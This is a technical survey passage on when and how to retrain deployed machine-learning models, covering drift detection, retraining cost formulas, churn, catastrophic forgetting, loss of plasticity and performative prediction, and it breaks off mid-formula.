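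Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built the false alarm deliberately in two classifiers of chest X-rays. Each classifier turns an image into a list h of 1,024 numbers and then computes the five outputs under study as

z = Wh + b.

The matrix W has only five rows, so h can move in 1,019 independent directions without affecting z. The researchers shifted h by an amount δ with Wδ = 0, which gives W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b and leaves the classifiers' outputs unchanged. An alarm that monitored a compressed version of h went off in all six of these tests, while an alarm on the outputs went off in none.

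They also tried 30 more ordinary changes to the images, such as blur and altered brightness. The alarm on h went off in 97% of these cases and the alarm on the outputs in 52%. The shift in the average predicted probability was the best guide to how much the predicted probabilities had worsened. The changes were artificial, and both classifiers were already mediocre on this set of images, so these rates may not carry over to a hospital. Watching the outputs can't solve the other problem either, because a fixed model computes its outputs from the inputs, and their distribution can't change if p(x) hasn't.

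Input alarms have nonetheless done reasonably well as retraining triggers in some tests. In *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, Shikhman (2026) retrained a simple classifier whenever an estimate of D rose well above its recent average, and compared this with retraining at every step. On artificial data, stock-market data and Wikipedia page views, the trigger retrained only 2% to 15% as often, with about the same loss. The stock-market result is weak evidence, because both policies had a loss of about 0.70 and always predicting a 50% chance would give 0.69, so there was no skill for retraining to preserve. On heartbeat recordings, the trigger did much worse than constant retraining, with a loss of 0.322 against 0.129. Shikhman attributes this to changes in the relation between the recordings and the diagnoses.

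Tracking accuracy can also miss drift. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which used X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged, found that a model's measured performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had changed. The paper argues for monitoring inputs where labels are expensive or slow to obtain. A cheap way to combine the two is to label a sample of recent cases whenever the inputs appear to have changed, which shows whether accuracy has fallen before anyone pays for retraining. This won't catch concept drift that doesn't change the inputs, so some regular labelling is still necessary.

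### The cost of waiting

Even a perfect alarm wouldn't settle when to retrain, because a small loss of accuracy may be cheaper than a new model. Suppose that a freshly trained model's losses grow by a dollars per day for each day since the last retraining, and that retraining costs c dollars. After t days the extra loss is at dollars a day. Over a cycle of T days this adds up to aT²/2, so the average daily cost, including the retraining, is

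c/T + aT/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + a/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/a).

With c = 800 and a = 4, T is 20 days. Retraining and staleness then cost $40 a day each, $80 in total.

The square root makes the interval fairly insensitive to errors in the estimates. Retraining every 10 days or every 40 would cost $100 a day, only a quarter more than the minimum. Retraining daily would cost $802 a day. But if staleness were a thousand times as expensive, as it might be for a large advertising system, the best interval would be about 15 hours. Such a system can also reduce c by making small updates to the existing weights, which is much cheaper than training a new model.

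The formula assumes that losses grow steadily and that retraining removes them. Both assumptions fail for a model that works for a year and then breaks down, or for one that recovers when the season changes. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) drops the assumption of steady growth. Its method, CARA, estimates how much worse the old model does on current data and weighs this staleness cost against the cost of retraining. It uses past data to find the best threshold or fixed interval for retraining.

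Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, go a step further and forecast the accuracy of models that don't exist yet. They divide time into steps. At each step the operator either pays for a retraining or keeps the current model. The total cost is

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates over all steps),

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a step wrong. If α is 0.1, a retraining costs as much as ten extra percentage points of error for one step.

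The method, called UPF, starts with a record of how well earlier models did on later data. A simple regression uses this record to predict future error rates from when a model was trained, how old it is and how much the data have shifted. Because these forecasts are uncertain, UPF treats each future error rate as a range of possible values. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the total cost of retraining and of keeping the current model, set so that the actual cost should stay below it 95% of the time. UPF retrains if retraining has the lower estimate.

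Regol and colleagues compared UPF with three versions of CARA and with three drift detectors, each at two sensitivities. Their results for predicting electricity prices in New South Wales show how much it helps to know the cost of retraining. In the table below, ADWIN is a detector that triggers retraining when a statistical test finds a change, and the last row gives the best possible schedule, calculated with knowledge of the future.

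| Policy | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, sensitive setting | 1.2 | 2.39 | 1.2 | 3.32 |
| CARA, fixed interval | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| CARA, cumulative threshold | 0.3 | 2.68 | 0.0 | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best possible | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

The detector ignores cost and retrains equally often in both cases. UPF retrains much more when the cost of retraining is low, though still less than half as often as it should. Averaged over a range of costs, UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA's was slightly lower on flight delays. UPF's margin over the next-best method was 18% on wildlife photographs but less than half a percent on three other datasets. The forecasts are also learned from past models, which a new service won't have. The main experiments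 used seven steps' worth.

The outcome of a retraining may become known only after a delay. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) treats retraining as a sequence of decisions in which feedback from earlier decisions arrives late. Its system uses LinUCB, an algorithm that estimates the reward of each available action in the current situation and adds a bonus for actions it has little data on. The system can either wait or update the model on the latest batch of 200 examples. The reward is the improvement in the model's score, minus penalties for computing time and for each update.

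The test used a stream of 120,000 flights, and the model had to predict which would arrive more than 15 minutes late. The main score was F1, which combines the share of late flights caught with the share of warnings that were correct. LinUCB, which chose when to update the model, scored 0.207, compared with 0.172 for updating every ten batches and 0.155 for updating after three high drift readings in a row. It also spent 88% less time on updates than the ten-batch schedule. A fixed schedule with about as few updates as LinUCB scored lower than LinUCB too, so making fewer updates doesn't explain the whole gain.

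The underlying model was so weak that we can learn little from these results about useful ones. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so calling every flight late would have given an F1 of roughly 0.30, well above all the policies. The three policies' balanced accuracy was between 0.500 and 0.509, and guessing gives 0.5. Oddly, when outcomes arrived ten batches late, F1 rose from 0.206 to 0.223 while the number of updates fell slightly, probably because single updates on 200 flights did this model about as much harm as good. Treating retraining as a sequence of decisions makes sense, but this experiment doesn't show that a learned policy beats retraining at a well-chosen interval.

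### Checking and releasing the new model

Before releasing a newly trained model, engineers usually start by scoring it and the current model on the same recent examples, which neither has trained on. Progressive validation provides such a score for models that update online. But recorded data cover only the items that the current model showed, so if the new model would have shown different ones, engineers also need to test it on live traffic. They send a random share of users to the new model and compare those users' clicks, purchases and complaints with everyone else's.

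Small differences take a lot of traffic to detect. If the click rate is 2%, an operator needs nearly 8 million displays in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.98% at the usual 5% significance level. A very large service collects that many quickly, but a small shop may never do so. A service that updates every minute cannot run a trial of that size on every update.

In a staged rollout, engineers send the new weights to a few serving machines first, then to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This catches crashes and gross errors and limits how many people they affect. Rollback means restoring the previous version, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT update in 2025. For a model that trains continuously, restoring the serving weights may not be enough. If corrupted data caused the fault, it has also affected the weights on the training machines, and the next update will bring the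 fault back unless engineers restore those weights from an earlier saved copy and remove the bad data.

Meta offers the teams that own its recommendation models three release processes, which balance safety against freshness differently. The slowest begins with tens of minutes of validation, including checks of the model's accuracy. Then 10% of the serving machines load the new version and run it for 15 minutes before the rest follow. In the middle process, Meta does a few minutes of light validation, then releases the update to all machines at once or in two stages a minute apart. In the fastest, Meta makes only basic checks before sending the new weights live, and relies on detecting failures and reverting quickly. Full copies of a model go through the slowest process because the model's structure may have changed. Partial updates use one of the other two.

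Meta says that the fastest option assumes failures are rare and do less damage than the fresh weights do good. As an invented example, suppose a service updates every minute and one update in 10,000 is bad, or about one a week. If the bad update cuts revenue by 5% and engineers revert it in ten minutes, the loss equals half a minute's revenue. If fresher weights raise revenue by 0.1%, they add about ten minutes' revenue over the week. But if nobody notices the fault for a day, it costs 72 minutes' revenue. The fastest option therefore works best when faults show up immediately. It offers little protection against an update that gradually makes the service worse, or one that harms something Meta doesn't measure. It may also be unavailable where a regulator has to approve changes, as with some medical software.

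### Churn

A new model can pass all these checks and still get things wrong that the old one got right. Churn is the change in individual predictions from one version to the next, most of which doesn't show up in average accuracy. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, point out that an update can change particular predictions unpredictably even as overall performance improves.

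A retrained model can make many new mistakes even when the training data hasn't changed. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If the disagreements split evenly, the second model corrects 52 of the first one's mistakes per 1,000 images and makes 52 new ones, which Yan and colleagues call negative flips. The change in accuracy is the share of images corrected minus the share of negative flips, so a one-point gain could come from correcting 1% of images with no negative flips, or from correcting 6% with negative flips on 5%. Even replacing a much older design with a far more accurate one produced negative flips on 3% of the images.

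Changing how a model is trained can reduce churn. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, with more weight on examples the old model had classified correctly. In a test with a smaller network, negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of images, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of many models cut negative flips to 1.7% and also lowered the error rate, but it required about fifteen times as many weights. For forecasting models, retraining less often may help. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that less frequent retraining did not make forecasts less stable and may have made them more stable.

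Developers can also estimate in advance which predictions retraining will change. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) recommends training one extra model on a resampled version of the data and checking where it disagrees with the original. On all eight chemistry datasets in the study, this identified the predictions that would flip on retraining better than the original model's uncertainty did. Researchers now also measure negative flips between versions of language models, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

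New mistakes are especially harmful when people have learned how to work with the old model. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people who make the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation. With experience, these people learn when to trust the model and when to overrule it. In the experiments, an update that made the model more accurate could make the person and the model together perform worse.

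A new model can be more accurate than the old one and still make the person using it less accurate, as an invented example shows. A clerk at a shop uses a model to help her review 1,000 orders for fraud, 200 of them from abroad. The old model is right on all 800 domestic orders but only 50 of the foreign ones, an accuracy of 85%. The clerk has noticed this, so she accepts its answers on domestic orders and checks the foreign ones herself, getting 190 right. Together they are right on 990 orders. The new model is right on 720 domestic and 180 foreign orders, an accuracy of 90%. If the clerk keeps working the same way, she accepts 80 wrong classifications of domestic orders and spends her time checking foreign orders that the model now mostly gets right. Together they are then right on only 910 orders.

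Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the fraud example, that is at most 770 out of 850, or 91%. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They propose adding a penalty for new errors to the training objective. A heavier penalty preserves more of the old correct answers but may reduce the gain in accuracy. The right balance depends on how much people rely on the old model's behavior.

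The cost of churn therefore belongs in c, along with the computing bill. If every new version of the $800 model also caused $2,400 worth of mistakes while staff got used to it, c would be $3,200 and the cheapest interval would double from 20 days to 40.

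## What repeated training does to a neural network

Continuing to train a network from its existing weights can harm it even if the data distribution stays the same. In some experiments, the updated network ends up less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same data, and after enough updates it can hardly learn anything new.

### Warm starts on data that hasn't changed

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, removed drift from the problem altogether. They split the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, randomly into two halves. One network trained on the first half until it stopped improving, and then on both halves together. Another trained on both halves from random weights. Both reached the maximum accuracy on the training images, but the warm-started network did worse on images that neither had seen. The pattern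 was similar on a harder collection, CIFAR-100, and almost absent on SVHN, an easier one. These are the results with Adam, a widely used training algorithm:

| Dataset and model | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy from a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer network | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN, 18-layer network | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 33.8% | 33.3% |

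Logistic regression, the model in the hand-worked click example, lost almost nothing. Its error has no poor local minima where training can get stuck, so the starting point matters little. A neural network can fit the same training data with many different sets of weights, and the starting point influences which set training reaches.

When new images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap between warm-started and fresh networks widened with each round. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to cause damage. Ash and Adams also tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks did match the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights bore so little relation to their starting weights that they had in effect started again.

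Part of the trouble seems to be an imbalance between old and new examples. After the first round, the network already classifies the old images confidently, so they barely push on the weights, while the new ones push hard. The remedy that Ash and Adams propose, "shrink and perturb", is to change every weight θ before each new round of training:

θ ← λθ + ε,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and ε is a little random noise.

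Shrinking all of a network's weights by the same factor can leave its predicted classes unchanged. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero, so shrinking all the weights doesn't change which units are active. In a three-layer network with no constant terms, multiplying every weight by λ = 0.6 shrinks the final scores to 0.6³, or about 22% of what they were. Their order stays the same, but the network becomes less confident, and a prediction of 98.2% in a choice between two classes drops to 70%. If that prediction was correct, the size of the error p − y grows from 0.018 to 0.30, so training on the old example again has a larger effect on the weights.

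With λ at 0.6, the network was as accurate as one retrained from scratch after every batch, and it trained much faster. Somewhat smaller values of λ did even better. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp and colleagues later found that shrinking and perturbing the weights made a warm start faster and more accurate than training from scratch, although a plain warm start was neither.

### How new learning overwrites old

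Ash and Adams kept the old images in the training data. A warm start on new data alone carries another risk, catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses earlier abilities. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) attributes this loss to training on a new task, which changes the weights an earlier task depended on.

Two weights are enough to show this. Suppose the online shop predicts daily sales of a rain jacket, in hundreds, as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is always 1 and x₂ is 1 only in summer. It sells 100 jackets a day in winter and none in summer. After training on winter data, the weights are (1, 0) and the winter prediction is correct. Then summer comes. The model predicts 1, the truth is 0, and the same update rule as before, with η = 0.5, gives

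(1, 0) − 0.5 × 1 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5).

The summer prediction is now exactly right, but the winter prediction has dropped from 1 to 0.5. The weights (1, −1) would have been right in both seasons, but they fit the summer data no better than (0.5, −0.5), because both give the same summer prediction.

Replay avoids this by mixing stored old examples into the new training data. If the shop now alternates one winter example with one summer example, each pair of steps closes a quarter of the remaining distance to (1, −1). After ten pairs the weights are about (0.97, −0.97). *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a similar approach at YouTube, where the ranking model trains from old data to new but draws its batches at random from a moving window of time. This keeps recent examples in the training data, though a window shorter than a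 year wouldn't bring back last winter's examples.

Another approach needs no old examples. Elastic weight consolidation, the method introduced in the 2016 paper, adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered earlier:

new loss + (μ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²,

where Fᵢ measures how important weight i was to the old task and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The winter predictions depend on w₁ and not at all on w₂, so F is (1, 0). Training on summer data then has to minimise

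½(w₁ + w₂)² + (μ/2)(w₁ − 1)².

Both terms are zero only at (1, −1), so the shop gets the right answer for both seasons without looking at its winter data again. In a real network, most weights matter somewhat to both tasks, so the penalty forces a compromise between them. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication that shares the original's title, confirmed on altered images of handwritten digits that the method greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows learning on new tasks.

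LinkedIn uses a version of this penalty in its feed and ads models. According to *LiRank* (2024), the company first trains each model from scratch, on 21 days of data for the feed and 14 for ads. It then updates the model on a day or half a day of new data at a time, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards both the latest model and the original one. Averaged over several updates, the feed model scored 1.02% higher than the original on an estimate of likes, comments and reposts, and the ads model's AUC was 0.18% higher. Each update took 96% less training time. However, the original model had seen none of the newer data, and LinkedIn doesn't report results for a plain warm start, which might have gained as much.

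### Why click models may forget less

The goal in benchmarks for forgetting is usually for a network to do as well on the first task as on the last, but an advertising company does not have this goal. Anil and colleagues note that click data becomes less relevant to future predictions as it ages, and that leaving out the oldest data is one way to save computation. Some designers of recommendation systems assume that forgetting helps under concept drift, according to *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025).

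The structure of click models also helps them keep what they learned earlier. In the jacket example, both weights moved because both features were present. In an embedding table, a training example changes only the rows it uses. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (Shamir and Lin, 2022) describes these rows as an insignificant share of the whole. If nobody sees a pair of ski gloves all summer, their row is unchanged when winter returns.

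This protection is only partial. Frequently used rows change constantly, and training touched 58% of the Meta model described earlier within ten minutes. The dense layers change with every example, so a row that hasn't been updated for months may no longer suit the layers that use it. *An Incremental Update Framework for Online Recommenders with Data-Driven Prior* (2023) warns that a model updated only on new data can overfit to the latest behaviour and lose information about users' long-term interests. For example, a model that reflects only what a customer did in May will serve her poorly if she buys camping equipment every June.

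### When a network stops learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, whether or not it still remembers the old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for this loss of plasticity in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two classes of photographs, such as cats and houses, drawn from a set of 1,000 classes. Each task had 1,200 training images, and the network went through them 250 times. Because the pairs were random, later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. The network got up to 88% of test images right on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear model, or worse, depending on the learning rate.

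In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five classes of images, then ten, and so on up to 100, with all the earlier images still available. At first it was more accurate than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. The largest decline came in reinforcement learning, where a network controlled a simulated four-legged robot. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then fell, and after 20 million steps the robot failed on every attempt. The ground and the task stayed the same throughout, though the robot's changing behaviour altered the data it learned from.

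Dohare and colleagues found several changes inside the failing networks. Some ReLU units were dead, meaning they output zero for every input. Training can't revive such a unit, because small changes to its incoming weights don't affect its output, so their gradient is zero. In a test with scrambled images of digits, up to a quarter of the units had died after 800 tasks. Weights had also grown, which can slow learning, and many of the remaining units had become near-duplicates. With Adam, about 60% of units died and the units became far less diverse than under plain gradient descent, although the weights were similar in size.

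Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units as training goes on. After each ordinary update, it revises a running score for every unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|,

where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over the weights leading out of it. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if later layers make little use of it. Now and then the algorithm picks the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore has no effect on predictions until training finds a use for it. It also starts with a score of zero, so it is exempt from replacement until it reaches a set age. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 1 in 100,000 per update, about one unit changes every 200 updates. This eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment and worked best of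 all the methods on the pairs of photographs.

According to the paper's abstract, only algorithms that keep injecting diversity into a network maintain plasticity indefinitely. But in the paper's experiments, L2 regularisation, a non-random penalty on large weights, let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 pairs of photographs, though it only partly prevented the loss of plasticity on scrambled digits.

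### How far the result carries over

Drift in deployment is usually more gradual than a switch from cats and houses to stop signs and buses. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether abruptness itself causes the loss of plasticity. They trained a network to memorise random labels for digit images, then repeatedly assigned new labels and trained it again. With sudden changes, accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance within 50 sets of labels. When they moved from one set to the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, and larger steps gave progressively lower accuracy.

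Their gradual transition fades the old labels into complete uncertainty before fading in the new ones. This may act a bit like shrinking the weights, and it is not how customers' tastes change. But a more natural version, which gradually replaces old examples with new ones, also preserved learning in a text task. Gradual change clearly helps, but it doesn't protect a network completely. Dohare and colleagues had already seen a tiny network lose plasticity when its inputs changed slowly, one bit at a time.

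Evidence from larger networks comes from Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained language models of 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting embeddings, on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (fragments of text) at each turn. After each full rotation they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which wasn't among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. At first, practice on other languages helped the larger models with Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly, and the turning point T, counted in turns, came later for models with more weights P:

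T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83.

Extrapolating this to a model with a billion weights puts the turning point at about 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens. The estimate fits earlier work, where billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after training on about 2 trillion tokens. The 314-million-weight model had improved on its first score by more than 1.5% before the trend reversed, so the turning point marks the start of a decline rather than a collapse.

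Three of the smaller models showed the same pattern when all eight languages were mixed throughout training, so neither abrupt change nor drift is necessary to produce it. The cause remains unclear. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer were nearly inactive, but the 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity without a build-up of nearly inactive units in its later training. Growth in the weights didn't reliably track the loss of plasticity either.

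*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds that keeping the effective learning rate from decaying too far reduces loss of plasticity, and that raising it again can restore much of the lost ability. This rate is roughly how far a training step moves the weights relative to their size. Other researchers are still working on partial resets, including *FIRE* (2026).

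### What is known about production recommenders

No published study seems to have measured loss of plasticity in a recommender that serves live users. Experiments on images and text can't settle whether it occurs there, because click models differ from those networks in some ways that make the loss more likely and others that make it less likely. A click model usually sees each example once, but that alone doesn't prevent the loss, since the network in the scrambled-digit test also saw each image only once per task. New users and items keep adding rows to the embedding table. In a system such as Monolith, which also deletes inactive rows, the table steadily gains fresh weights, much as a network does under continual backpropagation, but the dense layers do not.

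The training algorithm can also slow learning, even in a healthy network. Google's search-ads model uses AdaGrad, which divides each step by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients (a gradient measures how much the error on an example changes as a weight changes). If the gradients are all about the same size, the nth step is 1/√n as large as the first. A weight that has had 10,000 updates moves a hundredth as far as a new one in response to the same gradient. *ADADELTA* (2012) notes that the steps eventually shrink to zero, which stops training. Yet Anil and colleagues report that AdaGrad's schedule works well for their continuously trained model, better than schedules designed for a fixed number of steps. AdaGrad keeps a separate sum for each weight, so weights for new items still take large steps.

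Engineers also generally train a new model from scratch when they change its design, so it starts with its plasticity intact. If they do this often enough, loss of plasticity may never become visible. A company could check for it by training a copy of the running model from scratch on the same logs, then comparing how quickly the two learn from the next week's new campaigns. Until someone publishes such a test, the case for worrying about plasticity in click models rests on analogy.

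### Two runs on the same data

Training from scratch has a problem of its own, which is that doing it twice gives two different models. Anil and colleagues measure this by training a pair with the same design and data and averaging the relative difference between their predictions:

(1/M) Σ |p₁ − p₂| / [(p₁ + p₂)/2],

where M is the number of examples. If one model gives the rain jacket an 11% chance of a click and the other gives it 13%, the difference is 17%. For neural networks at Google the average has been as high as 20%, even between models with equal overall accuracy. Shamir and Lin, who also work there, say that more training data doesn't shrink it.

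Random starting weights are one reason retrained models differ, as Yan and colleagues showed with a pair of image classifiers, but using the same starting weights each time doesn't solve the problem. Many machines train the model in parallel, so updates arrive in a slightly different order each time and rounding errors differ. Small deviations early in training can lead to very different weights. Order can also affect whether a model attributes clicks to an ad or to its position on the page. Anil and colleagues imagine one model that has mostly seen good ads at the top of the page and attributes their clicks to position, and another that first saw good ads lower down and attributes the clicks to the ads themselves. Both may predict the same click rates for those ads. Once deployed, the first model will show fewer ads, because it undervalues good ones in low positions.

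These differences cause trouble for both engineers and users. An experimental model's gain in a live test can vanish when engineers retrain the same design for release. Shamir and Lin describe a person who sees two attractive job listings, opens one, and later finds that the same search no longer shows the other.

Averaging three separately trained networks cut the difference in Google's ads model from 17% to 12%, and training them to make different predictions from one another before averaging cut it to 10%. But using several networks complicated the system, and with the same amount of computation, an ordinary average was less accurate than a single network. A smaller change, smoothing the activation function, worked better. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, and Shamir and Lin say such corners make the outcome so sensitive to the order of updates. They replaced the corner with a short curve,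 (z + β)²/4β for sums z between −β and β. A single network with this function had a difference below 10% and was also 0.1% more accurate, a gain that Google considers significant.

The Google engineers advise against relying on the last model's weights as a starting point to keep versions alike, because every later model can inherit a poor solution. The method also doesn't work when the new design has different weights. Differences between models can also grow after release. Two models that disagree slightly will show different ads and collect different clicks, and if each then trains on its own log, they will disagree more.

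## When predictions change the data: the theory of repeated retraining

Whether such disagreements grow or die out depends on how strongly a model's predictions affect the data it trains on next. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized this question in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant may default and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

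They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when someone deploys a model with weights θ. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ),

where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on one example z. The weights appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. Ordinary retraining deals with only one of these effects. It takes the data from the current model θ_t as given and finds the weights that fit them best:

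θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ).

Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization. It is an idealised form of retraining from scratch on the latest data, with unlimited examples and a perfect fit every time.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

The paper's simplest example is a biased coin, which can stand for a video site with two kinds of visitor. Let X be +1 for sports fans and −1 for everyone else, and let Y be 1 if the visitor watches a sports video. The model has a single weight θ and predicts a chance of

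1/2 + θX,

while the true chance is

1/2 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the difference in taste that exists regardless of the predictions, and ε is the extent to which predictions make themselves come true, perhaps because the site gives a video a better position when the model predicts that the visitor will watch it.

Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, and start with θ = 0. The model predicts 50% for everyone, but 70% of fans watch and only 30% of the others do. Retraining therefore sets θ to 0.2. The site now promotes sports to fans, and the share who watch rises to 74%, so the next retraining gives θ = 0.24 and the one after that 0.248. Each round follows the rule θ → μ + εθ, which settles at

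θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

The model now predicts that 75% of fans will watch, and 75% do. It is performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data that results from its predictions would not change it.

But another model has a lower performative risk. With squared error as the loss, the average works out as

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2θ(μ + εθ) + θ²,

which is 0.1875 for the stable model. The minimum is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3, where the loss is 0.1833. This performatively optimal model predicts that 83% of fans will watch, when only 77% do. It exaggerates, but the exaggeration pushes fans' behaviour closer to certainty, and that saves more than the inaccuracy costs. If the site retrained this model, θ would drop to 0.267 and then drift back to 0.25.

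Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguish between lowering performative risk by learning, which means fitting current data better, and by steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under such a model always support keeping it, even when a better one exists. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), an operator can confirm that a model is stable by retraining on the data it produces, but to confirm that it is optimal, the operator would have to know how people would respond to every other model.

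### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the weights change. Two models whose weights are Δ apart produce data distributions at most εΔ apart in earth mover's distance (the least average distance examples would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other). The smoothness β limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when an example moves by one unit. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The loss rises from its minimum at least as fast as a parabola with that curvature, so only one set of weights minimizes it.

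The proof combines the three. If two deployed models differ by Δ, their data differ by at most εΔ, and the gradients computed from those data differ by at most βεΔ. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, a gradient difference of that size can move the minimum by at most βεΔ/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by a factor of at most

ρ = εβ/γ.

If ρ is below 1, the distance from the stable model shrinks every round, wherever training starts. On the video site, β and γ are both 2 (counting only changes in Y, since X doesn't respond to the model), so ρ is 0.2. The distances are 0.25, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, each a fifth of the one before.

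In that case, two retrainings close more than 90% of the gap, but with ρ = 0.9 it could take 22. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved that some problems do converge this slowly. They also found that, under related assumptions, training on an equal mix of the last two rounds' data converges for feedback up to about 15% stronger than the limit for training on the latest data alone.

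Weak feedback also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L bounds how fast the loss changes as an example changes. A company whose predictions barely affect its users can therefore get nearly the best available result by retraining on recent data.

### When it cycles or runs away

Suppose a model predicts a single number θ, and the resulting outcome is 0.2 + 1.5θ. With squared error, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.95, 1.625 and so on without limit. There is a stable prediction at −0.4, but retraining moves away from it. If the coefficient on θ were −1 instead of 1.5, so that a higher prediction lowered the outcome, retraining would alternate between 0 and 0.2 forever.

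With one weight, anyone who knows the response can find the stable point by solving an equation, but with many weights this can be extremely hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, for which computer scientists don't expect an efficient algorithm. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the weights. Engineers could try to increase γ, and so bring ρ below 1, by adding a penalty on large weights. But the penalty also changes the problem, and Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it can eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

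Retraining can cycle however weak the feedback is if the loss has no curvature. In a counterexample from the 2020 paper, the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. If the deployed θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying θ = −1 makes y negative, and the loss is then lowest at θ = +1. Retraining keeps jumping between these two extremes because the loss is linear in θ, which puts its minimum at an endpoint.

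Sudden responses to predictions can also keep retraining from settling. A navigation app might predict how congested a shortcut will be, from 0 (empty) to 1 (jammed). If the prediction is below 1/2, everyone takes the shortcut and jams it; otherwise, everyone stays away. No prediction is stable, because the outcome never matches it. After a prediction of 0 the outcome is 1, so retraining sets the prediction to 1, the road empties, and the next prediction is 0 again.

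The outside world can calm a loop of this kind. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study data of which only a part responds to the model:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t,

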